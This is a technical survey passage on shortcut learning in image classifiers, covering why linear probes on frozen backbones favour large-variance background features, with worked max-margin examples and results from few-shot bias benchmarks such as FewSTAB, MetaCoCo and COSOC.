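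A list of encoded features can be misleading. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained a linear probe on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, to tell freight cars from passenger cars, two ImageNet classes of railway carriage. They also used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's representation, each roughly corresponding to a visual concept. The dominant direction in these pictures represented trains in general, which doesn't help distinguish the two classes. Bender and colleagues then altered pictures along one direction at a time and recorded which changes reversed the probe's prediction. Some of the directions that reversed it changed the body of the carriage, a relevant feature. Another added or removed a view down a receding railway track and reversed the prediction in 40 pictures.

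## Why classifiers prefer the feature that is easier to use

The probe for railway carriages could have relied on the carriage body alone, but it also used the view down the track. A representation usually contains several features that fit the labels, and training divides the weight among them. The weight each feature gets depends on how well it predicts the label, how large it is in the representation, and how many labelled examples there are.

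### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a learner can extract and use it, regardless of its predictivity.

They generated artificial data to vary the two independently. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the potential shortcut. Each number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean *yμ*, so its sign matches the label with probability *ρ* = Φ(*μ*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is the feature's predictivity. A *μ* of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a *μ* of 1.04 gives 85%.

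The researchers then multiply each number by an amplification factor *α*, place the result along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two vectors to make the input. Raising *α* makes a feature larger without changing its sign, so its availability rises while its predictivity stays the same. They can also lower a feature's availability by passing it through layers of a random network, whose transformation a learner has to undo.

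The shortcut and the intended feature are correlated, so even an ideal classifier may use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure only how far a classifier's reliance on the shortcut exceeds the optimal level. They record the classifier's decisions on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features' values and calculate how much more closely the decisions follow the shortcut than the intended feature. They then subtract the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier to get the shortcut bias, which is zero when both classifiers favor the shortcut equally.

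When both features had a predictivity of 90%, an eight-layer network relied more on the one that was easier to use. With enough amplification, it preferred a shortcut that predicted the label less well than the intended feature. In one setting that produced a bias toward the shortcut, the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and was amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks with nonlinear layers were more biased than linear ones.

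A factor of 64 is extreme, but smaller differences were enough to bias classifiers trained on pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each picture and encoded one feature in the colour of each shape. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was less predictive than the square's. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason classifiers use it so readily.

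Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background predicted it less often. The networks used the background more than an optimal classifier would. Enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background made them rely more on the bird. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with a frozen backbone and a new last layer also responded to these changes, although they think pretraining helped.

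With natural images, researchers risk circular reasoning if they call a feature available because networks overuse it, since availability then can't explain the overuse. The edited backgrounds avoid this problem because the researchers chose the edits in advance and then checked whether the networks' reliance changed as expected.

### What a linear probe minimises

Hermann and colleagues found almost no shortcut bias in linear models, but this doesn't show that a linear probe on a frozen backbone is safe. They trained those models on 3,200 examples from two overlapping classes, which no linear classifier could separate perfectly. A least-squares fit to such data has one best set of weights for the informative features, so doubling the size of a feature halves its weight and leaves the predictions unchanged.

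When a few-label probe is trained on 40 images with 2,048 numbers per image, infinitely many weight vectors will normally classify every labelled image correctly. Which of these the probe learns depends on the training procedure.

The usual loss, log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w*·*z*))), never quite reaches zero. Once all the labelled images are on the correct side, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the weights longer, and their direction gradually approaches that of the max-margin classifier. Adding a penalty on large weights and letting it shrink towards zero leads to the same direction. Leaving out the intercept, the max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector *w* that satisfies

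*y*ᵢ(*w*·*z*ᵢ) ≥ 1 for every labelled image *i*.

Here *y*ᵢ is the label and *z*ᵢ is the image's representation minus the average representation. The squared length ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

Holstege and colleagues rewrite this length in a way that makes the preference visible. The covariance matrix of the representations has perpendicular directions *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, each of length 1, along which the data are uncorrelated. Let *λ*ₖ be the variance along *q*ₖ. Dividing each image's position along *q*ₖ by the standard deviation gives the whitened coordinate *s*ᵢₖ = (*q*ₖ·*z*ᵢ)/√*λ*ₖ, which has variance 1 in every direction. The matching weight is *v*ₖ = √*λ*ₖ(*q*ₖ·*w*). The two square roots cancel in the score, but not in the length:

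*w*·*z*ᵢ = Σₖ *v*ₖ*s*ᵢₖ

‖*w*‖² = Σₖ *v*ₖ²/*λ*ₖ

The sums include only the directions in which the labelled images vary, because weight in any other direction would add length without changing a score. In whitened coordinates, *v*ₖ measures how strongly direction *k* affects the predictions, and *v*ₖ²/*λ*ₖ is the amount that this influence adds to the squared length. The same influence adds 1/25 as much along a direction with variance 25 as along one with variance 1, so minimising the length favours features with large variance. A fixed penalty on the squared weights has the same effect, because it adds a multiple of this sum to the loss.

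A feature's scale connects its availability to the geometry of the representation. Multiplying a feature by *α* multiplies its variance by *α*² and divides the squared weight needed to use it by *α*². The linear models that Hermann and colleagues studied had enough data to make the size of this weight irrelevant, but a probe with 40 labels does not. Their readout on the frozen ResNet-50 fits this explanation, since they trained it on 800 to 1,200 images, fewer than the 2,048 numbers that represent each image.

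### A worked example

Suppose a representation contains only two numbers. The first represents the object and is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second represents the background and is +5 for water and −5 for land. The second number could be larger because it combines 25 numbers in the original representation that are each +1 for water and −1 for land, which gives a length of √25 = 5. In all three cases below, the best intercept is zero.

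In the first case, object and background agree in every labelled image, so they predict the label equally well in training. Every waterbird is at (1, 5) and every landbird at (−1, −5), so the only constraint is *w*₁ + 5*w*₂ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies it is (1, 5)/26, or about (0.038, 0.192). For a waterbird on water, the object contributes 1/26 of the score and the background contributes 25/26, or 96%. A new waterbird on land, at (1, −5), scores 1/26 − 25/26 ≈ −0.92, so the probe classifies it as a landbird.

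Labeling one waterbird on land adds a second constraint, *w*₁ − 5*w*₂ ≥ 1. Summing the two constraints shows that *w*₁ must be at least 1, so the shortest solution is now (1, 0), and the probe no longer uses the background.

Real representations are messier, because each image also has peculiarities that the other labelled images lack. Suppose a third coordinate is 20 for the labelled waterbird on land and zero for every other image. This coordinate can stand for many small peculiarities, since differences of 1 in 400 coordinates also have a combined length of 20. The second constraint becomes *w*₁ − 5*w*₂ + 20*w*₃ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is (1, 4, 2)/21, or about (0.048, 0.190, 0.095).

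| Labelled images | Weights | Squared length | Score of a new waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching backgrounds only | (0.038, 0.192) | 0.038 | −0.92 |
| One waterbird on land added | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a private coordinate of 20 | (0.048, 0.190, 0.095) | 0.048 | −0.90 |

In the third case, the labelled waterbird on land scores 1 only because the probe has memorised the image, whose private coordinate contributes 40/21. A new waterbird on land lacks that coordinate and scores 1/21 − 20/21 = −0.90. Memorising the exception adds less than 0.01 to the squared length, whereas relying on the object alone would add 0.96.

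A private coordinate much smaller than 20 has the same effect. For a coordinate of size *s*, a new waterbird on land scores (100 − 24*s*²)/(100 + 26*s*²), which is negative whenever *s* exceeds about 2.04. A conflicting label therefore corrects the probe only if the image is hard to memorise.

### Memorising the exceptions

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports behaviour like that of the third case in experiments on much larger training sets. An overparameterized model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. For Waterbirds, the researchers passed each image through a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, multiplied the representation by a random matrix, set negative results to zero and trained a linear classifier on the output. They could vary the classifier's size from 1 to 10,000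 features by changing the matrix. Each of the four combinations of bird and background had the same total weight in the loss.

The classifier with the lowest worst-group error on test images, 26.6%, had 90 features and still misclassified 17.7% of the training images in its worst group. Classifiers large enough to classify every training image correctly had a worst-group test error of at least 42.4%, although their average test error was lower. They made the most test errors on waterbirds on land, the smallest group.

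Sagawa and colleagues explain this preference by counting how many images a classifier has to memorise. In their theoretical model, the intended feature is noisier than the spurious one, such as the background. A classifier that uses the background has to memorise only the images whose background conflicts with their label, so the squared length of its weight vector grows with the number of those images. A classifier that uses the noisier intended feature has to memorise a constant fraction of all the images. If conflicting images are rare enough, using the background gives the shorter weight vector.

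Their simulations support this account. When 90% of examples were in the matching groups and the spurious feature was much less noisy than the intended one, large classifiers had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small classifier. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, large classifiers did better than small ones. The formal theorem is less relevant in practice because it covers only data with at least 2,000 matching examples for each conflicting one, while Waterbirds has 19.

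The account also explains why giving conflicting images more weight in the loss does little for a large classifier. The max-margin constraint *y*ᵢ(*w*·*z*ᵢ) ≥ 1 is the same for every image, whatever its weight in the loss. Deleting matching images changes the problem because it removes constraints. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, leaving 4.6% of the Waterbirds training set, larger classifiers had lower worst-group error.

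### When the object predicts the label perfectly

When the intended feature is noisy, the background can help a classifier predict the label. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether classifiers still use the background when the intended feature is not noisy. They studied tasks in which the object fully determines the label, a linear classifier can use the object, and the background takes one of two values and is independent of the object's other details given the label.

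The simplest such task has four kinds of example, one for each combination of object and background. This is the second case in the table, where the max-margin classifier ignores the background no matter how rare the conflicting images are. In practice, however, classifiers do use the background even when the object determines the label. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to two effects, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

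Geometric skew arises because it takes longer weights to classify many images than to classify a few. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, the researchers found that the max-margin weights grew with the number of training images. They suspect that larger sets contain more hard examples, but they do not prove this. Let *r* be the length of the object weights needed to classify only the conflicting images, divided by the length needed to classify all the images. When *r* is small, a classifier can save length by letting the background handle the matching images and using the object only for the rest. For a background coded ±1, the weight *w*ₛ on the background satisfies

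1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*ₛ ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

As conflicting images disappear, *r* approaches 0 and the lower bound on the background weight approaches 1. When the two lengths are equal, the upper bound is 0 and the classifier can't rely on the background in the direction of the correlation. Between these extremes the bounds are loose. For example, if the squared length grew in proportion to the number of images, 5% conflicting images would give *r* = 0.22 and a lower bound of only about 0.05.

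Statistical skew affects even the four-example task, because training stops before it reaches the max-margin solution. Suppose the two-number representation again has 38 matching images and 2 conflicting ones. If the weights start at zero, all the images affect the first step equally, so the weights move along the average of *y*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, which is (1, 4.5). A conflicting image then has a score proportional to 1 − 22.5, which is negative, so the classifier gets it wrong. Later steps reduce the influence of the background, but they become smaller as the classifier fits the images. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's contribution, relative to the object's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. At that rate, the relative contribution at *t* = 1,000 does not halve until *t* = 1,000,000. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger.

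To isolate this effect in neural networks, they started with equal numbers of matching and conflicting images and copied the matching ones until the ratio was 10 to 1. Copies add no new constraints, so they don't change the max-margin solution for a linear classifier. But the networks relied more on the spurious feature when the training set included the copies.

Longer training can therefore help with statistical skew, but it also gives a large model time to memorise exceptions. After one pass through Waterbirds, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 behaved almost as if it used only the background, so early stopping did not protect it. The errors that remained after it had fitted every training image are consistent with memorisation, though accuracy figures alone can't establish it.

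### Whitening the representation

If large-variance directions are too easy for the probe to use, one remedy is to whiten the data before training. Whitening centres the data, removes correlations between coordinates and scales each coordinate to variance 1, so every direction has the same variance. The squared length then becomes Σₖ *v*ₖ², and the background's large variance no longer makes it easier to use. Standardisation, which is more common, scales each number in the representation separately and leaves the correlations between them, so a background spread over many correlated numbers can still have a large combined variance.

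In Holstege and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. Whitening also significantly raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. Results were similar with a DINO vision transformer, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

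Whitening did not significantly improve worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, a text dataset in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It did make the classifier use directions with less variance. Negation words correlate with contradiction in this dataset, but Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in this sense and that the task may require it. Their method relies on the assumption that large-variance features are the spurious ones, which the labels do not test. If the object had the larger variance, whitening would remove an advantage that the user wanted to keep.

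They also combined whitening with three existing last-layer corrections. On Waterbirds, whitening improved the two that retrain the layer on a validation set. Most of the other differences in worst-group accuracy were not significant, and one method lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI. They found that these methods had usually already reduced the classifier's dependence on large-variance directions, which left less for whitening to correct.

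The Waterbirds result does not show that whitening works with few labels. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone on all 4,795 training images, 240 of which had conflicting backgrounds, then used the same images to estimate the covariance and train the probe. Someone with 40 labels has much less information about how object and background vary separately, and may have none.

In the first case of the worked example, there is no conflicting image. All the labelled images lie on the line through (1, 5) and (−1, −5), so they vary in only one direction. Whitening can rescale the data along that line, but it can't separate the object from the background. After conversion back to the original coordinates, the weights are again (1, 5)/26, and a new waterbird on land still scores −0.92. The researchers' more stable covariance estimate changes the variances but keeps the directions, so it gives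 the same answer.

Whitening also doesn't help in the third case, where the sample includes a conflicting image that the probe memorises. Three labelled images show this when a private coordinate is available: a waterbird on water, a landbird on land and a waterbird on land. Whitening places the three at equal distances from one another, and the max-margin classifier scores each at exactly +1 or −1. The ordinary probe already gave them these scores, and the weights do not change.

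Whitening with a covariance matrix from a larger collection that includes mismatched backgrounds would remove the preference for the background, but it would not create a preference for the object, because the two always match in the labeled examples. In the two-number example, a probe trained on those examples would have weights (0.5, 0.1), so object and background would contribute equally. A new waterbird on land would score zero because the two contributions cancel.

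With many labels, some of them conflicting, whitening can do better than a tie. Holstege and colleagues analyse a model in which the intended feature has mean *y* and the spurious feature is *γ* times a variable with mean *a*. Here *a* is the background's sign, *ρ* is the correlation between *a* and *y*, and *σ*² is the noise variance of both features before multiplication by *γ*. As the number of examples grows, along with an even larger number of pure noise coordinates, the weights after whitening approach

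intended feature: (*ζ* − *ρ*²)/(*ζ*² − *ρ*²)

spurious feature: *ρσ*²/(*γ*(*ζ*² − *ρ*²))

where *ζ* = 1 + *σ*². Multiplying the second weight by *γ* gives the spurious feature's average contribution to the score, in which *γ* cancels. The size of the background no longer matters.

One of their simulations has the same proportions as the worked example, with *γ* = 5 and noise coordinates of combined length 20. It uses 1,000 examples, about 10% of them conflicting, and *σ* = 0.1. With these values, the formulas give average contributions of 0.97 from the intended feature and 0.02 from the spurious one. As *ρ* approaches 1 and conflicting examples disappear, both contributions approach about 0.5, so the two features are tied again.

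### Shortcut features as patterns that networks learn first

The max-margin argument describes the end of training for a linear classifier. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also describe what happens during training, using the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a small training step on one image changes a network's output for another image. It can be split into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue *λ*. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the remaining error along a pattern shrinks as exp(−*ηλt*), where *η* is the learning rate and *t* is the training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

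For a linear network, each pattern is a direction in the data, and its eigenvalue is the average squared value of the data along that direction. With centred data, this is the variance *λ*ₖ from the max-margin formula. The max-margin classifier therefore needs smaller weights to use directions with large variance, and the network learns those directions faster.

Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters, such as landbirds on land or waterbirds on land. If the vectors to the cluster centres have similar lengths, directions towards larger clusters tend to have larger eigenvalues. The classifier therefore learns the direction of the larger cluster, landbirds on land, long before that of waterbirds on land.

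Large clusters can also dominate after training has finished. Suppose the cluster centres are perpendicular, cluster *k* contains a share *π*ₖ of the data and has a centre of length *m*ₖ, and every cluster has variance *σ*² in each direction. With squared error, the final weight on the direction of cluster *k* has size *π*ₖ*m*ₖ/(*σ*² + *π*ₖ*m*ₖ²). In Waterbirds, landbirds on land make up 73% of the training images and waterbirds on land 1.2%. If these two groups were clusters with centres of length 1 and a variance of 1, their weights would be 0.42 and 0.012, a ratio of about 36 to 1. With a variance of 0.001, the weights would be 1.00 and 0.92. Rare groups lose influence when images within a group vary a lot, because the classifier can't fit every group exactly.

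Lim and colleagues conclude that the max-margin preference is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They support this with spectral decoupling, a method that penalises large outputs so that training does not keep enlarging the classifier's margins. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which still depends on cluster sizes.

This conclusion also applies to whitening, because Holstege and colleagues show that one form of spectral decoupling is equivalent, for a linear model, to whitening with a penalty on large weights. Their formulas lead to a similar result. Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 1 in the simulation's settings makes the average contributions 0.40 from the intended feature and 0.24 from the spurious one, so the spurious feature supplies over a third of the total. When the object is hard to read, the background adds information about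 the training labels. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on new data from the same source.

These results are consistent with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models have little shortcut bias, because they measured reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier, which may itself use the background. In their kernel analysis, availability has no effect in linear networks, but networks with a ReLU layer, which sets negative values to zero, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and *μ*. The analysis assumes little variation within each class, an assumption that Lim and colleagues consider risky for real images.

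To test their account on photographs, Lim and colleagues measured availability by how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel's largest patterns. For labels *g* on a sample of images and a kernel matrix *K*, availability is *g*ᵀ*Kg*/(‖*g*‖²‖*K*‖), where ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. With a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the network's test predictions. The test therefore shows that the labels the network ended up following were easy to learn, but not that the measure could have identified them in advance.

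The theory covers linear networks and normally distributed clusters, and its account of learning speed assumes infinite width. Experiments with ResNet-18 suggest that the pattern extends beyond these conditions, but Lim and colleagues report that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. A large eigenvalue also does not always mean a large influence after training. Moving a cluster's centre farther from zero raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight the trained classifier needs. A large cluster whose centre is close to zero may therefore be slow to learn and still have a strong effect on the trained classifier.

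## What a handful of labels leaves undecided

A classifier's preference for easy features matters most when the labels fit more than one feature. Tamkin and colleagues call a task ambiguous when the training data do not specify the behaviour the user wants for every possible input. Their example is a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles. Sorting these objects by colour or by shape gives the same labels, so the data do not show how to classify a blue square.

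Four rules fit the labels. The two features allow four kinds of object, but the labels cover only red squares and blue circles, so a rule can put blue squares and red circles each in either class. A classifier could sort by colour, sort by shape, put only red squares in the first class, or put everything except blue circles there. Labelling a blue square would leave two rules, and labelling a red circle as well would leave one. In general, *k* two-valued features allow 2ᵏ kinds of object, and each kind without a label doubles the number of rules that fit. With four features and labels for two kinds, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit.

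A set of Waterbirds images with only matching backgrounds has the same structure as the red squares and blue circles, since it covers only two of the four combinations of bird and background. A small sample can have this structure because it happens to contain no conflicting examples, or because a feature unrelated to the label happens to match the label in that sample.

### Missing conflicts

Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the images in a large collection, and someone labels *n* of them, drawn independently at random. The chance that none of the *n* is a conflicting example is 0.95ⁿ. The table gives this chance for three strengths of correlation.

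| Share of images that match | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |

If a spurious feature matches the label in 95% of images, a sample needs 59 labeled images to have a 95% chance of including at least one where the two conflict. If they match in 99% of images, it needs 299.

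These figures count conflicts of either kind, and in Waterbirds most of them are landbirds on water. A random sample of 40 training images has a 63% chance of containing no waterbird on land. Labelling 20 landbirds and 20 waterbirds instead lowers that chance to 36%, because 5% of waterbirds appear on land. Even then, the sample has only a 41% chance of containing both kinds of conflict.

The calculation assumes that each image is an independent draw. Ten photographs of gulls from one afternoon at one lake share a background, so they count as little more than one draw. Someone who collects images in a few sessions will therefore miss conflicts more often than the table suggests. Even finding one conflict may not be enough, since a probe can memorise a single exception.

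### Coincidences

A feature can also match the labels by luck. Suppose there are ten labelled images, five from each class, and each image has a certain feature with probability ½, independently of its label and of the other images. The feature separates the classes perfectly if it is present in all five images of one class and absent from all five of the other. Two of the 1,024 equally likely patterns do this, so the chance is 1 in 512. Among 1,000 such features, about two are expected to separate the classes.

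The average of two holds even if the features are correlated, because expected values still add. Correlation does change how the perfect matches are spread across samples. If all 1,000 features are independent, 86% of samples contain at least one perfect match. If the features come in groups that vary together, more samples contain none and a few contain many. Rare features match much less often. A feature present in 10% of images separates the ten labels in only about one in 85,000 samples.

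A backbone represents each image as continuous numbers, which makes coincidences more common. With five labeled images per class, a number separates the classes if all five of its values for one class are higher than all five for the other. There are 252 ways to choose which five images have the highest values, and two of them separate the classes, so a number unrelated to the label does so with probability 1/126. If all 2,048 numbers from a ResNet-50 were unrelated to the label, about 16 would still separate the ten images.

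These matches disappear quickly as labels are added. With ten images per class, the expected count falls from 16 to about 0.02. Combinations of numbers remain a problem for longer, since a probe can usually still use them to fit 40 labels.

More labels reduce both problems, but a coincidence favours a different feature in each sample, while a real correlation keeps favouring the same one. Training on several random samples can therefore expose a coincidence, because the classifier's mistakes will change between samples. If every sample comes from the same lake and the same garden, the mistakes will look consistent and nothing will seem wrong.

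### Labelled images chosen to share a bias

Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark, FewSTAB, by choosing labelled images that all contain an incidental attribute and test images in which that attribute no longer matches the class. Each task has five classes that the network did not see in training, with one or five labelled images and 15 test images per class.

A captioning model called ViT-GPT2 describes every image, and software extracts the nouns and adjectives from the captions as attributes. This produced 1,111 attributes for the 20 test classes of miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An attribute counts as spurious for a class if it appears in the captions of some but not all of the class's images.

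FewSTAB then assigns one spurious attribute to each of the five classes. Each labelled image must have its own class's attribute and none of the other four. Each test image must lack its own class's attribute and, where enough images exist, have another class's attribute. For example, if the labelled vases are blue and the labelled bowls are green, a green vase makes a good test image.

The classifier might still succeed by using an attribute that FewSTAB did not select. To make this less likely, Zheng and colleagues calculate the share of candidate test images that have each remaining attribute. They then add up the shares for the remaining attributes in each image and choose the images with the lowest totals.

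They tested ten methods on 3,000 tasks and recorded the accuracy on the worst class in each task. One method, ProtoNet, averages the representations of each class's labelled images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The table shows its results on miniImageNet. Random guessing would give a worst-class accuracy of about 9%, because the lowest of the five class accuracies is usually below their average of 20%.

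| ProtoNet's worst-class accuracy | One label per class | Five labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 21.96% | 51.95% |
| Biased tasks | 14.03% | 32.07% |
| Difference | 7.93 points | 19.88 points |
| Share of accuracy lost | 36% | 38% |

Zheng and colleagues interpret the larger difference at five labels as a higher degree of spurious bias, since five images demonstrate a correlation better than one image does. This is plausible, but the accuracies do not establish it. With one label, ProtoNet is so close to guessing that its accuracy can't fall much further. From one label to five, the loss as a share of accuracy hardly changes on miniImageNet, rises from 47% to 51% on the larger tieredImageNet, and falls from 26% to 21% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. ProtoNet was also more accurate on biased tasks with five labels than with one. The two columns come from different networks,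 one trained on one-label tasks and the other on five-label tasks.

Keeping the number of labelled images fixed gives a better test of their influence. Zheng and colleagues also ran five-label tasks in which they chose the test images by the same method but drew the labelled images at random. ProtoNet scored 43.37% on these tasks, compared with 51.95% on fully random tasks and 32.07% when the labelled images shared a bias. Replacing random labelled images with biased ones therefore lowered accuracy by 11.30 points. The other 8.58 points of the drop occurred even with random labelled images, perhaps because the selected test images are unusual and harder to recognise. Across all ten methods, the average drop from fully random tasks was 6.67 points with random labelled images and 15.05 with biased ones.

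The captions are a weak point of the benchmark. ViT-GPT2 and a second captioning model, BLIP, found only about a third of each other's attributes on miniImageNet. A real feature of the class can also count as spurious if the captions sometimes omit it, as BLIP's did with bird parts on CUB-200. Zheng and colleagues found that the ten methods ranked almost identically with either captioner, so errors in the captions affect the size of the loss more than the comparison between methods. Methods that did well on biased tasks mostly did well on random ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.95 at five labels on miniImageNet.

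All ten methods used ResNet-12, a small network, on images 84 pixels wide. For miniImageNet, the researchers trained it on 38,400 images from 64 classes, far fewer than a modern backbone uses. Three newer methods that learn without labels also lost accuracy. The best of them, BECLR, fell from 55.20% to 37.32% with five labels, but it also used 84-pixel images. The choice of labelled images can therefore strongly affect a classifier, but these figures are a poor estimate of the loss with a backbone such as DINOv2.

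### Photographs collected by context

FewSTAB selects from existing datasets, so it depends on captions to identify backgrounds. For *MetaCoCo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead collected photographs by searching the web for a class together with a context, such as "dog on grass". After about 2,500 hours of manual checking, they had 175,637 images of 100 classes in 155 contexts. They trained on 64 classes and tested on 20 others, drawing the labelled and test images from either the same contexts or different ones.

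MetaCoCo reports that methods did better when the contexts were the same, and concludes that they use contextual information. However, many of its contexts describe the object rather than its surroundings, such as "wood" or "round" for tables, "open" for doors, and "double decker" for buses. A network trained on single-decker buses might fail on double-deckers because they look different, even if it uses no shortcut.

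Zhang and colleagues also use CLIP to argue that MetaCoCo has stronger spurious correlations than other benchmarks. They measure the similarity between CLIP's vectors for each image and its class name. MetaCoCo averaged 0.142, the lowest of the 18 datasets they compared, while miniImageNet averaged 0.211. They attribute the low value to context that weakens the link between image and label. Yet Quick Draw, a collection of line drawings without backgrounds, scored only 0.168, so low similarity can have other causes. The measure also does not test whether a classifier relies on context.

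The results for self-supervised learning are mixed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does not suit this problem, partly because adding a self-supervised task, recognising how an image had been rotated, lowered ProtoNet's accuracy with one label per class from 43.14% to 40.65%. Another task, putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order, raised accuracy to 45.43%. Networks trained with MoCo and SimCLR, which learn by matching different views of the same photograph, scored much higher.

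| Method on MetaCoCo | Network | One label per class | Five labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | ResNet-18 | 43.14% | 57.84% |
| ProtoNet with rotation task | ResNet-18 | 40.65% | 54.31% |
| ProtoNet with shuffled pieces | ResNet-18 | 45.43% | 58.91% |
| MoCo | ResNet-50 | 56.90% | 70.65% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 58.12% | 71.21% |

The larger network may explain part of MoCo and SimCLR's advantage. All these figures are also average accuracies, so they do not show whether the advantage comes from resistance to shortcuts or from better recognition overall.

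Both benchmarks include interventional few-shot learning (IFSL), a method designed to counter spurious correlations. On MetaCoCo, with one label per class, adding IFSL to four existing methods changed each method's accuracy by less than a point. On FewSTAB's biased tasks, adding it raised one method's worst-class accuracy by about 3 points and lowered another's by about 3.

### Cropping images to the object

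Removing backgrounds is a more direct test of whether a network relies on them. In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021) hand-cropped part of miniImageNet to a box around each object. They trained networks on either the cropped or the original images, then tested them on new classes with five labeled images per class.

Cropping the images in the new tasks always improved accuracy. Networks trained on crops did much better than those trained on originals when tested on cropped images, but slightly worse on uncropped images. Luo and colleagues suggest that networks trained only on crops never learn to deal with cluttered scenes. A network trained on an equal mixture of crops and originals did relatively well on both kinds of image.

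These results seem to contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that backgrounds help classification, but those networks were tested on the same classes they were trained on. A network that has learned that birds often perch on branches can use this to recognise more birds. That knowledge helps much less in telling guitars from drums, and may mislead the network if one of the guitars was photographed near a branch.

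Luo and colleagues also trained a network on all 64 training classes. Cropping the images in the new tasks raised its accuracy from 62.67% to 66.69% with one label per class and from 80.22% to 82.86% with five. The gain in points was smaller with five labels, but cropping removed a similar share of the errors, 11% with one label and 13% with five. This comparison is not clear evidence that backgrounds do more harm when labels are scarcer. Cropping also makes the object larger, which may account for part of the gain.

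Few people would crop every image by hand, so Luo and colleagues developed COSOC, which looks for the object automatically. Before the main training, it takes random crops of each training image and groups similar crops within each class. It discards groups that appear in fewer than half of the class's images and treats crops close to the remaining groups as likely to contain the object. The network then trains on a mixture of these crops and whole images.

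For a new task, COSOC takes seven crops of each labelled image and looks for content that the images of a class share. If *v*ₖₙ is the representation of crop *n* from image *k*, the method finds the vector *ω* that maximises

Σₖ maxₙ cos(*ω*, *v*ₖₙ).

For each class, COSOC searches for a vector that lies close to one crop from every labelled image in that class. It removes those crops and repeats the search, giving each later vector less weight. It then compares crops of the test image with each class's vectors.

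COSOC raised accuracy on uncropped images to 69.29% with one label per class and 84.94% with five. Part of this gain comes from using several crops of an image, which improves accuracy even without a search for shared content. COSOC scored about 2 points higher than the same network using averaged crops.

Its success also depends on which images have labels. If five pictures of a dalmatian have different backgrounds, the dog is the main thing they share. But if all five show the dalmatian on the same lawn, they also share the grass, and nothing in the search favours the dog. With one label per class, there are no other images in the class to compare, so COSOC skips that step and uses the crops as they are. The method therefore seems likely to help least when the labelled set is most ambiguous, although Luo and colleagues did not test it on sets chosen to share a background.

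### One labelled image per class

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, tested larger backbones on images 224 pixels wide. The backbones were CLIP, DINOv2, MoCo-v3 and EVA-02, which learns to predict CLIP's representation of hidden patches. They mainly wanted to create one synthetic image per class that could replace a whole training set, but for comparison they also trained linear probes on one real image per class, using ten different random selections of images.

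They used Waterbirds and *Spawrious*, a benchmark with four breeds of dog. By their description, each breed has its own environment in the *Spawrious* training images: bulldogs in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds on mountains and labradors in snow. In the test images, each breed appears in another breed's environment, such as bulldogs on mountains. A classifier that used only the environment would get every test image wrong.

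| Backbone | *Spawrious*, one image per class | *Spawrious*, all images | Waterbirds, one image per class | Waterbirds, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.2 ± 4.4% | 50.4% | 71.9 ± 4.5% | 86.0% |
| DINOv2 | 68.1 ± 8.1% | 78.1% | 57.1 ± 8.6% | 95.5% |
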